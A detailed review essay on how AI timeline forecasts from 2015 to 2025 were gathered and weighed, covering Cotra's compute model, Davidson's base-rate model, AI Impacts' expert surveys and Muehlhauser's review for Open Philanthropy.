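# Reviews of the evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, 2016 to 2025

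## What a review of AI timelines has to combine

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. There are a growing number of forecasts of when it might arrive, called "AI timelines". They come from surveys of AI researchers, mathematical models, prediction platforms and individuals, and they differ by decades. Since the mid-2010s, a few organisations have therefore written reviews that gather several timelines and draw an overall picture from them.

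### How to read a timeline

In its full form, a timeline is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives for each year the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. For example, Ajeya Cotra built a model in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reads Cotra's curve as giving a probability of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve also shows when the probability reaches a given level. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. The year at 50% is the median date, which is the number people usually quote. Half of the probability lies after the median, and in Cotra's model 22% lies beyond 2100.

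A median on its own can mislead. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2021 that gives about 6% by 2030, close to Cotra's figure, but only 20% by 2100, so its median falls after 2100. The two models' medians are about half a century or more apart, but someone planning for the next few years would find that the models nearly agree.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The researchers didn't give probabilities for the years between those points or for the distant future, so those come from the shape of the fitted curves.

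### Milestones that differ

A curve means little until one knows what it is a curve of. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". That leaves a good deal to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version that AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

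- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver.

Open Philanthropy also published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" it had in mind, because others use "transformative" for much smaller changes.

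Older terms compare machines with people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that these terms imply that the systems to worry about are human-like or very general. One such term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a system that matches or beats an ordinary person in most occupations. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) proposed a more precise test. After at most six months of training, the machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the surveys that Grace and colleagues report, says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than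 human workers". A machine that costs a thousand times a human wage would fail this test but could pass Muehlhauser's.

The same surveys ask about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not employers use the machines.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and here each forecaster sets a separate test. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, asked when a system could pass for human under hostile questioning, against a top-5% human with experts to consult. In a 2022 tournament for superforecasters (people with a proven record in short-range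 forecasting), one AGI question turned on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

Karnofsky meant TAI to be the least restrictive of these terms. A system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up science enormously could count as transformative even if it could do little else. A consistent forecaster should therefore usually give TAI a higher probability by any given date than the more demanding milestones. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give TAI a 50% chance by 2040 and full automation of labor a 10% chance by the same date. These forecasts are consistent, but averaging them gives 30%, which the forecaster would reject as a forecast of either milestone.

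Definitions do not explain every gap between forecasts. HLMI and full automation of labor look like nearly the same event, yet their median dates in the 2023 survey were about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. A review that uses only one of the two questions can therefore shift its estimate by decades. Averaging the answers would be reasonable if the wording alone produced the gap, because both would then be noisy measures of the same belief. It would be a mistake if respondents pictured different events, for instance because they took full automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

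### Four kinds of source

**Surveys** of AI researchers go back to 1973. The respondents know the technology but are not experts in forecasting, and Karnofsky suspected that most answer off the cuff. Their answers also change with the wording of the question.

**Compute models** start from the amount of arithmetic that goes into training an AI system. The best known is Cotra's "biological anchors". Cotra estimates how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that many. Cotra takes the human brain as a proof of concept and derives six guesses of the computation required, which Epoch AI sets out. The lowest is the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32 (a median of about 10²⁸ operations, with a weight of 5%). The highest is all the computation in evolution since the first neurons (10⁴¹, 10%). Three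 more assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power, and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped: up to about 17 minutes' worth (10³², 15%), 12 days' worth (3 × 10³⁴, 30%) or 32 years' worth (10³⁷, 20%). The sixth bases the number of the network's adjustable parameters on the size of the human genome (10³³, 10%). The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low. To estimate when the required computation becomes affordable, Cotra projects that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The probability of TAI by a given year is the probability that affordable computation exceeds the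 requirement by then.

At those rates, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by about two and a half years, or by about four once spending reaches its ceiling. The shortest and longest of the three neural-network guesses are five powers of ten apart, so the choice between them moves the date by well over a decade. Cotra considers this the largest uncertainty in the model. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the dates could be too early because, besides computation, a laboratory needs a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at tasks like scientific research, which may prove prohibitively hard. The dates could also be too late, because researchers may find something far more efficient than brute trial and error.

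Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". One reader replied that people should stop averaging this model with others and derive all their timelines from variations on it. That would make most reviews pointless, but it assumes the framework is sound, and the other sources are useful partly as a check on that assumption.

**Base-rate models** estimate when AGI will arrive from how long similar efforts tend to take, leaving aside the details of AI. Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never yet happened: after *n* failures in a row, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually taken as the start of the field, counts as one failed trial, the rule gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036. But at the time of the conference,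 the rule would have given AGI an absurdly high 50% chance within a year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability" of about 1/300, based on comparable cases such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. In the simplest version, the chance for the coming year is then 1/(300 + *n*). After 65 failures that is 1/365, which adds up to about 4% by 2036. The estimate also depends on when serious efforts began, how quickly failures should lower it, and what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in researchers' accumulated work or in computation, many more trials fit into the coming years, and the estimate rises to 8% or 15%. Davidson's weighted combination comes to 8%, with a plausible range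 from 1% to 18%. The result is a "semi-informative prior", a starting estimate that uses only a little of the evidence.

A reader of Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, objected that the method counts the failure to build AGI twice, since we call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it. Davidson replied that the label would have fitted in 1956 too, but conceded that hindsight might have made the first-trial probability too low.

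Davidson takes the outside view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for forecasting from reference classes and history. Cotra takes the inside view, forecasting from the details of the technology. A drawback of Davidson's approach is that AI achievements short of AGI cannot directly raise his estimate; only faster growth in the number of researchers or in computation can.

**Forecasting platforms and teams** make up the last group. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions, while Samotsvety and the superforecasters are selected groups. The newest regular source is a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned since the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent forecasts about AGI. AI Impacts (2015) notes in its overview of timelines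 that prediction markets cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout. This is a weakness here because some forecasters think human-level AI might cause human extinction.

Epoch AI divides the four groups into two categories. Compute and base-rate models produce model-based forecasts, which follow from explicit assumptions. Surveys, platforms and teams produce judgment-based forecasts, which are people's views all things considered. Those people may well have read the models, so the two categories overlap in their evidence.

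### From sources to a headline estimate

Anyone who reviews the evidence on AI timelines has to choose a milestone, choose sources, make them comparable, weight them and state a result. Some reviewers make these choices openly, while others hardly mention them. Even a bare list of forecasts requires someone to decide which ones to include.

Reviews commonly merge forecasts of different milestones without addressing the differences further. AI Impacts pooled surveys by "collapsing a few slightly different definitions" of human-level AI. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) also put different milestones into one table, but explained in a footnote that the sources forecast something at least as capable as the AI in question, so they should, if anything, understate its probability. Stating the likely direction of the error is better than giving a general warning, because readers can correct for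 it.

Reviewers choose sources by very different rules. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, set a low bar and included every analysis AI Impacts could find, but still ended up with a short list. AI Impacts' 2015 dataset of public predictions is a corrected version of one that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had commissioned. Muehlhauser excluded all but one survey because the others had sampled mostly outsiders or enthusiasts, or had not chosen participants by an objective rule. Epoch AI excluded influential work that lacked explicit probabilities.

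Making sources comparable can change a forecast considerably. In 2021, Karnofsky published probabilities for three dates, the earliest being "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI ignored that one and fitted a curve to the two later ones, which gives 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs, but still included the 24% in its average.

Some reviews weight their sources numerically. Epoch AI's staff scored each source for trustworthiness, though the formula that then merges the forecasts can matter even more than the scores. More often, reviewers weigh the sources in prose. In 2016 Karnofsky relied much more on long conversations with a few technical advisers than on any survey. Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of experts and their weaknesses. The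 version titled *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable. Two broader overviews from 2024, Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI* and AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, are more descriptive. The second sorts its material into aggregate predictions, individual predictions and detailed models.

The results come in just as many forms, from a dataset to a single averaged curve.

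| Date | Author and organisation | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Grace, AI Impacts | List of timeline analyses, with commentary |
| May 2015 | AI Impacts | Dataset of public predictions |
| June 2015, updated to 2023 | AI Impacts | Overview of surveys, prediction markets and analyses |
| October 2015, revised 2016 | Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Narrative review with a personal confidence interval |
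| May 2016 | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | Minimum probability within 20 years, with reasons |
| 2021 | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy (on the blog Cold Takes) | Table of approaches and personal probabilities for three dates |
| 2023 | Epoch AI | Weighted averages of models and of judgments |
| 2024 | Qureshi, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, Effective Altruism Forum | Narrative survey of notable predictions |
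| December 2024 | AISafety.info | Introductory overview |
| March 2025 | Todd, 80,000 Hours | Comparison of five groups of experts |

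## AI Impacts' collections of surveys and predictions

In 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong sorted the predictions into categories and used them in papers of 2012 and 2014. AI Impacts corrected the list in 2015 and combined it with the surveys it knew of. AI Impacts (2015) put the total at 1,300 predictions, but this overstates the evidence because 888 of them came from a single informal online poll of readers by a blogger named Klein. Other surveys supplied about 350, and only 65 were statements people had made outside any survey.

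### Cleaning the list

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how AI Impacts reduced MIRI's list from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results listed as one person's forecast, and predictions made within ten years of an earlier one by the same person. It also removed entries that were not about general AI, and some that seemed to come from a biased search. It added a few predictions that MIRI had missed, and kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, with reasons for most of them, so that others could check its decisions.

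The cleaning made little difference to the typical date. Armstrong and Sotala had converted each statement into a single "median" year, and the median of those years was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few extreme predictions dominate the mean. AI Impacts did not recheck Armstrong and Sotala's own findings, most of which were qualitative. Whether experts differ visibly from non-experts, for instance, is a matter of judgment.

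Few people say in which year they think the probability of AI reaches 50%, so AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each person: the latest year in which the person implied that AI was still unlikely to exist, and the earliest year from which the person implied that it was likely. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second, a few years later than under Armstrong and Sotala's reading. The second figure is an upper bound, because someone who expects AI by 2020 will say yes when an interviewer asks about 2060, and the dataset will then list 2060 as the prediction.

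AI Impacts' 2015 overview reported a median of 2042 for individual statements. That matches the median for statements made since 2000, a subset of the full 65. Within that subset, the median was 2030 for six futurists, 2033 for 13 researchers working on AGI, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers and 2101 for six other people. These groups are so small that one or two more predictions could move their medians by years.

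The surveys seemed to agree much better. Six had asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of having arrived, and all six had medians between 2040 and 2050. However, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on four of the six, and those four shared one definition of the milestone. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), three of the six sampled people at AGI conferences, who either work on general AI or take a strong interest in it. Only two sampled AI researchers in general, with 55 participants in total.

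### Are the predictions too optimistic?

AI Impacts published these dates without adjusting them for bias, but it did look for several biases that people had suspected.

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both effects would make AGI researchers' predicted dates too early. But these researchers also know the most about the problem, so the 18-year gap between their median date and that of other AI researchers could reflect knowledge as well as bias. AI Impacts leaned towards bias as the explanation, and expected people whose work is further from AGI to be more accurate.

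The surveys give only mixed support to the idea that people further from the field predict later dates. Müller and Bostrom surveyed participants at an AGI conference and some of the world's most cited AI researchers, and both groups gave a median of 2040. In a larger survey by Walsh in 2017, 548 non-experts gave a median of 2039, while 200 AI experts gave 2061.

A second suspicion is that people with startling predictions are more likely to publish them. To test this, AI Impacts compared survey answers with public statements by similar people. In three of seven comparisons, the survey gave a later date, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In three it fell within the range of the statements, and in one it was two years earlier. AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. This figure is rough because the largest gap comes from Bainbridge's survey of 26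 technologists, and the dataset had very few statements from comparable people. If, because of the upper-bound problem, some statements give later dates than the people making them had in mind, the true gap is larger.

A third claim, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If so, older people should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. A sample of at most 65 could miss a weak tendency, but a strong one would have shown up.

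Early optimism about AI may have been limited to a few people who spoke in public, as the second bias would lead one to expect, despite the familiar story that AI researchers have always been wildly optimistic and always wrong. Six public statements from before 1980 all predicted a wait shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years, which had a 1.6% probability of happening by chance. But in 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Fewer than a third expected this within 20 years, almost a third chose 50 years, and the rest expected it to take longer. Their median wait of 50 years was longer than in any of the surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for a 50% date, whose medians were all under 40 years.

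Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, and AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) uses this to dispute the view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. The similarity is weak evidence, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. Also, if people say "about 30 years" whenever they are asked, their answers contain little information about when AI will arrive.

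AI Impacts thought the differences between its sources amounted to "a small number of decades". It had a plausible case for moving the dates later, but only a handful of comparisons from which to estimate how much later. Leaving the dates alone was reasonable, but it means that the "2040 to 2050" range in the 2015 collection reflects uncorrected answers from groups that AI Impacts suspected of optimism.

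### The survey table

The 2015 database had ten surveys and two borderline cases: a set of interviews by Kruel and an informal poll by Robin Hanson. Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. About half said 5–10%, and hardly anyone said more. At 10% every 20 years, the full progression to human-level ability would take 200 years, far longer than any other survey implied. Because Hanson had asked only about the past, this looked like a possible case of the outside view giving much later dates than the inside view. Larger samples have not supported this. When AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers in 2023, the median answer implied human-level performance in the respondent's own area within 19 years.

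By January 2024 the table had 20 entries. Besides Walsh's survey, the additions included one by Gruetzemacher in 2018, one in 2019 that the table lists under GovAI, a research group, and three by AI Impacts. The following rows show the range.

| Year | Survey | Participants | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | – | 2022 (choice of three waits) |
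| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | – | 2085 (no probability given) |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | – | 2040 |
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom, AGI conference | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom, philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, most cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2040 |
| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
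| 2016 | ESPAI | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh, AI experts | 200 | – | 2061 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher | 164 | – | 2074 |
| 2019 | GovAI | 296 | 20% | 2059 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 461 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 1,714 | 15% | 2047 |

The table suggests that researchers became more optimistic by 2023, but its suggestion that they had become more pessimistic around 2016 is doubtful. Between Müller and Bostrom's surveys and the first ESPAI, the participants changed from mostly conference groups with an interest in general AI to researchers who had published machine learning papers. The milestone changed from matching a typical person in most professions to beating human workers at every task, and the form of the question changed too. All three changes make the median later, so it could have moved from the 2040s to 2061 without any researcher changing their mind.

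AI Impacts lists the exact wording each survey used, which lets readers notice this. The page is also out of date. According to its summary, surveys since 2016 put the dates for a 10% chance in the 2030s, with one exception in 2046, but its table gives 2029 and 2027 for the last two ESPAI waves. AI Impacts marks the page as incomplete.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The early surveys were small, and many sampled whoever attended a conference. For ESPAI, AI Impacts instead writes individually to every author it can reach from leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. It surveyed authors from the same conferences again in the summer of 2022, when 738 people took part. In October 2023 it expanded to six venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 answered. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey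 on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same, so the three waves are much easier to compare with each other than with the older surveys. The 2019 survey in the table followed up on ESPAI but is less comparable because it changed many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts assigns most questions to random subsets of the participants. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, which is the number in the table above, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. These are the combined results:

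| Wave | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Some write-ups give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 wave, which is the figure AI Impacts first published. According to Grace and colleagues, small code changes and better data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The median for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then fell by 13 years in the roughly 14 months before October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that the four new venues had not caused the drop, because participants from the original two conferences held very similar views to the full sample. A statistical test on those who had answered in the same format in both years also found that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

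It is less clear what the researchers changed their minds about. The survey also covers narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the expected dates for the 32 tasks common to both waves moved earlier by only one year on average. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks moved later. Someone who had concluded from ChatGPT that AI was progressing faster across the board should also have expected the near-term tasks sooner. Perhaps respondents revised their general impression of the field more than their view of any particular skill.

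The dates for full automation of labor deserve less trust than their precision suggests. They moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Half of the participants answered only about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so their answers didn't cover any date after 2073. Any estimates for them in the 22nd century come from the curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to those answers.

Expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods that credits the point to AI Impacts. But AI Impacts made the point mainly about people who work on AGI, and ESPAI surveys researchers from across machine learning. Only 7.6% of the 2023 participants had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. The response rate of 15% could allow considerable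 bias, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this rate is normal for a survey of this size and describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and participants were paid about $50 from a budget partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did take part expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than participants who studied elsewhere. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date than 2047. This is the opposite of the bias one would expect if people who expected HLMI early were more likely to respond, although comparing backgrounds cannot reveal differences of opinion between people with the same background.

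Grace wrote in the same October 2025 FAQ that AI Impacts had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". In January 2026, that announcement was still the latest entry on the AI Impacts blog. The April 2026 review of forecasting methods mentioned above still uses the median of 2047, which is based on answers that were by then two and a half years old.

### Two wording effects

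In every wave, respondents have given very different dates when asked about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labor). The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the raw answers, in which the difference is even more striking. When AI Impacts asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation of labor.

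Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest occupation to automate could easily make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does. The answers about the last occupation are somewhat at odds with this, since the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, and neither typically involves much manual labor.

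The second effect is that participants give later dates when the question fixes the years than when it fixes the probabilities. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way. In 2023, the fixed-probability answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the fixed-year answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. Fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

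The older surveys that asked for a 50% date used fixed probabilities, the form of question that gives earlier answers. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to 2050 is therefore best compared with the 2040 from the half of the 2023 sample that was asked the same way, rather than with 2047.

The form of the question changed the answer by 17 years, and the choice between tasks and occupations changed it by about 70. Both effects are larger than the 13-year shift that attracted so much attention. The shift is still informative, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of questions in both waves, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. ESPAI is better for detecting changes in opinion than for establishing what that opinion is. Grace, who leads the survey, seems to hold a similar view of the dates. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why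 expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, report that Grace regards such guesses as only weak evidence.

### A catalogue without a rule

AI Impacts has expressed some preferences, for surveys over public statements and for people further from AGI over those closer to it, but it has never turned them into weights. A reader who wants a single date could justify 2040 (the most cited researchers), 2047 (the largest and most recent sample), 2074 (Gruetzemacher's practitioners) or 2116 (the largest sample again, asked about occupations).

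Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that even a single survey can give different dates depending on the method of analysis. Treating HLMI and full automation of labor as two descriptions of one event, and pooling the responses with equal weight, put the 50% date at 2073. Using the median probability for each year instead of the average hardly affected that date but made the curve steeper. With both changes, the curve reached 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, compared with 2031 and 2110 for the original HLMI curve. Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers made almost no difference.

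Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. Statisticians often recommend the geometric mean of odds as an alternative, but it is unsuitable here because many participants answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. The case for pooling answers to the two questions is stronger, provided both questions are about the same event.

Adamczewski argues on practical grounds that readers will remember one number whatever the survey's organisers do, and will choose the one they like if the organisers offer two. Of seven academic articles that cited the 2023 dates, six gave only the HLMI result and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but the 50% column in AI Impacts' own table of surveys also includes the HLMI dates (2061, 2060 and 2047) and omits those for full automation of labor.

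Adamczewski prefers to report a range and the extent of the disagreement rather than a median. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the participants gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Many were nearly certain that labor would be fully automated by 2100 and many others were nearly certain that it would not, so few of them would accept the average of their probabilities.

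## Open Philanthropy's first review, 2015 to 2016

AI Impacts collected forecasts and mostly left readers to weigh them. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, weighed the evidence himself in a review of October 2015, which he revised three times up to July 2016. He takes each kind of evidence in turn, explains in words how far he trusts it, and reaches a personal range of dates without using a formula. He also didn't search the literature for the review. He had followed the small field since 2011, thought he knew where to find its best work, and relied heavily on AI Impacts. The review therefore depends a great deal on his judgment, and on whether others can follow how he got from the evidence to the range.

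The milestone is the precise version of HLMI described earlier, in which a machine must match paid workers in 95% of occupations. Muehlhauser presents the numbers in this definition as one choice among many. Someone interested in jobs might require a machine to match workers in 70% of occupations, with a year of training and at the cost of a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the performance of a worker at the 90th percentile, at any cost. By the time a machine reached 95% of occupations, it would probably be vastly superhuman at many of them, so the effects people care about could come well before the milestone. But hardly any existing forecast defines its target this carefully. Muehlhauser admits that it is unclear how to combine forecasts with such different targets, and he doesn't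 use the definition again.

### Surveys and hardware trends

Only one group of survey participants met Muehlhauser's standards for participant selection. In May 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most cited living authors in AI, as listed in a Microsoft database, and 29 replied. Their median estimates were 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The means were later, at 2034, 2072 and 2168, because a few people named very distant years.

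AI Impacts' table of surveys gives 2040 as the 50% date for the most cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom's tables give 2050 for this group, and 2040 as the median for all four groups they surveyed combined. On their figures, the most cited researchers expected HLMI ten years later than the people at the AGI conference did, which fits AI Impacts' suspicion that people who work on AGI are optimistic.

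It was reasonable to ignore the pooled result because, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, only these 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI conference. Muehlhauser's reason for excluding the Greek AI association is less clear, since the association admits only published AI researchers. Its 26 respondents also gave a median of 2050, so including them would not have changed the middle date.

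The 29 replies also have problems. Counting citations over a whole career favours older researchers, and Müller and Bostrom describe the group as senior. They also excluded anyone who ticked "never" from the averages. Across all four groups, 28 people did so for the 90% date, so the average for that date is too early. Muehlhauser was more worried that people who expected HLMI soon had been keener to reply. Müller and Bostrom had pressed 17 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, and the two who replied gave earlier dates than the group's median and mean, which is mildly reassuring but a very small sample.

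Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash when nobody can see a path to it, and anything later seems overconfident. He drew only a modest conclusion from the surveys, that experts did not agree that HLMI was at least a century away, though they could have. He suggested repeating the survey every three to five years with up to 300 top-cited researchers, and running a Delphi exercise, in which participants revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing one another's answers.

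Muehlhauser turned next to trends, because an earlier study of technology forecasts had found that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than asking experts. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and then work out when that much will be affordable. The results he took from AI Impacts varied widely. The equivalent of a brain already cost about $3 an hour according to a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, while another method suggested that AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055.

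Muehlhauser gave this approach very little weight, for four reasons:

- Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.
- Brains do not work much like today's computers.
- Better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware and the other way round, so no fixed amount of computation corresponds to a level of ability.
- Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, and every allowance for the difficulty of software that he had seen was a guess.

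If the $3 figure was right, the hardware for HLMI was already cheap in 2015, and something else was missing. Cotra's 2020 model was also based on computation, but it estimated how much would be needed to train a system, which accounts for part of the software problem. Muehlhauser noticed that hardware trends and expert opinion pointed to similar dates, but he thought the experts had probably heard of the trends.

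### Lower bounds and disruptions

Another way to forecast is to list what current systems cannot do and guess the shortest time in which researchers could fix it. For example, if HLMI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with machine learning, and nobody is close to any of these, then it may be at least 20 years away. Similarly, the most general system of 2015 could not beat all the games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, so human-level play on every PlayStation 3 game might be at least 15 years away. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone base such bounds on much more than gut feeling, but he relied partly on this reasoning when he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years.

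The bounds also assume that research continues at a foreseeable pace. In 2013, Muehlhauser had listed events that could change that pace, including the end of Moore's law, a collapse of society, a breakthrough in neuroscience and a decision to stop for safety reasons. He also listed a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, and by 2015 he thought this might have been happening as he wrote the list. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had observed that several applications were now good enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, which drew in more investment. Muehlhauser did not put a probability on any of these events. Some would bring HLMI closer and others would delay it, so they mostly justify a wider range.

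### What past forecasts can teach

People often told Open Philanthropy that AI researchers had always promised too much, and that it should therefore discount current forecasts. To test this, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their sources for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*

He concluded that there had been real hype, but that it peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by about 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

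Other well-known examples are less reliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon unaided for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Muehlhauser is less convincing about Herbert Simon, another of the founders, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people could keep that advantage, by being relatively cheaper at those jobs, even if machines could do every job. Such machines would pass Muehlhauser's test for HLMI, which allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker.

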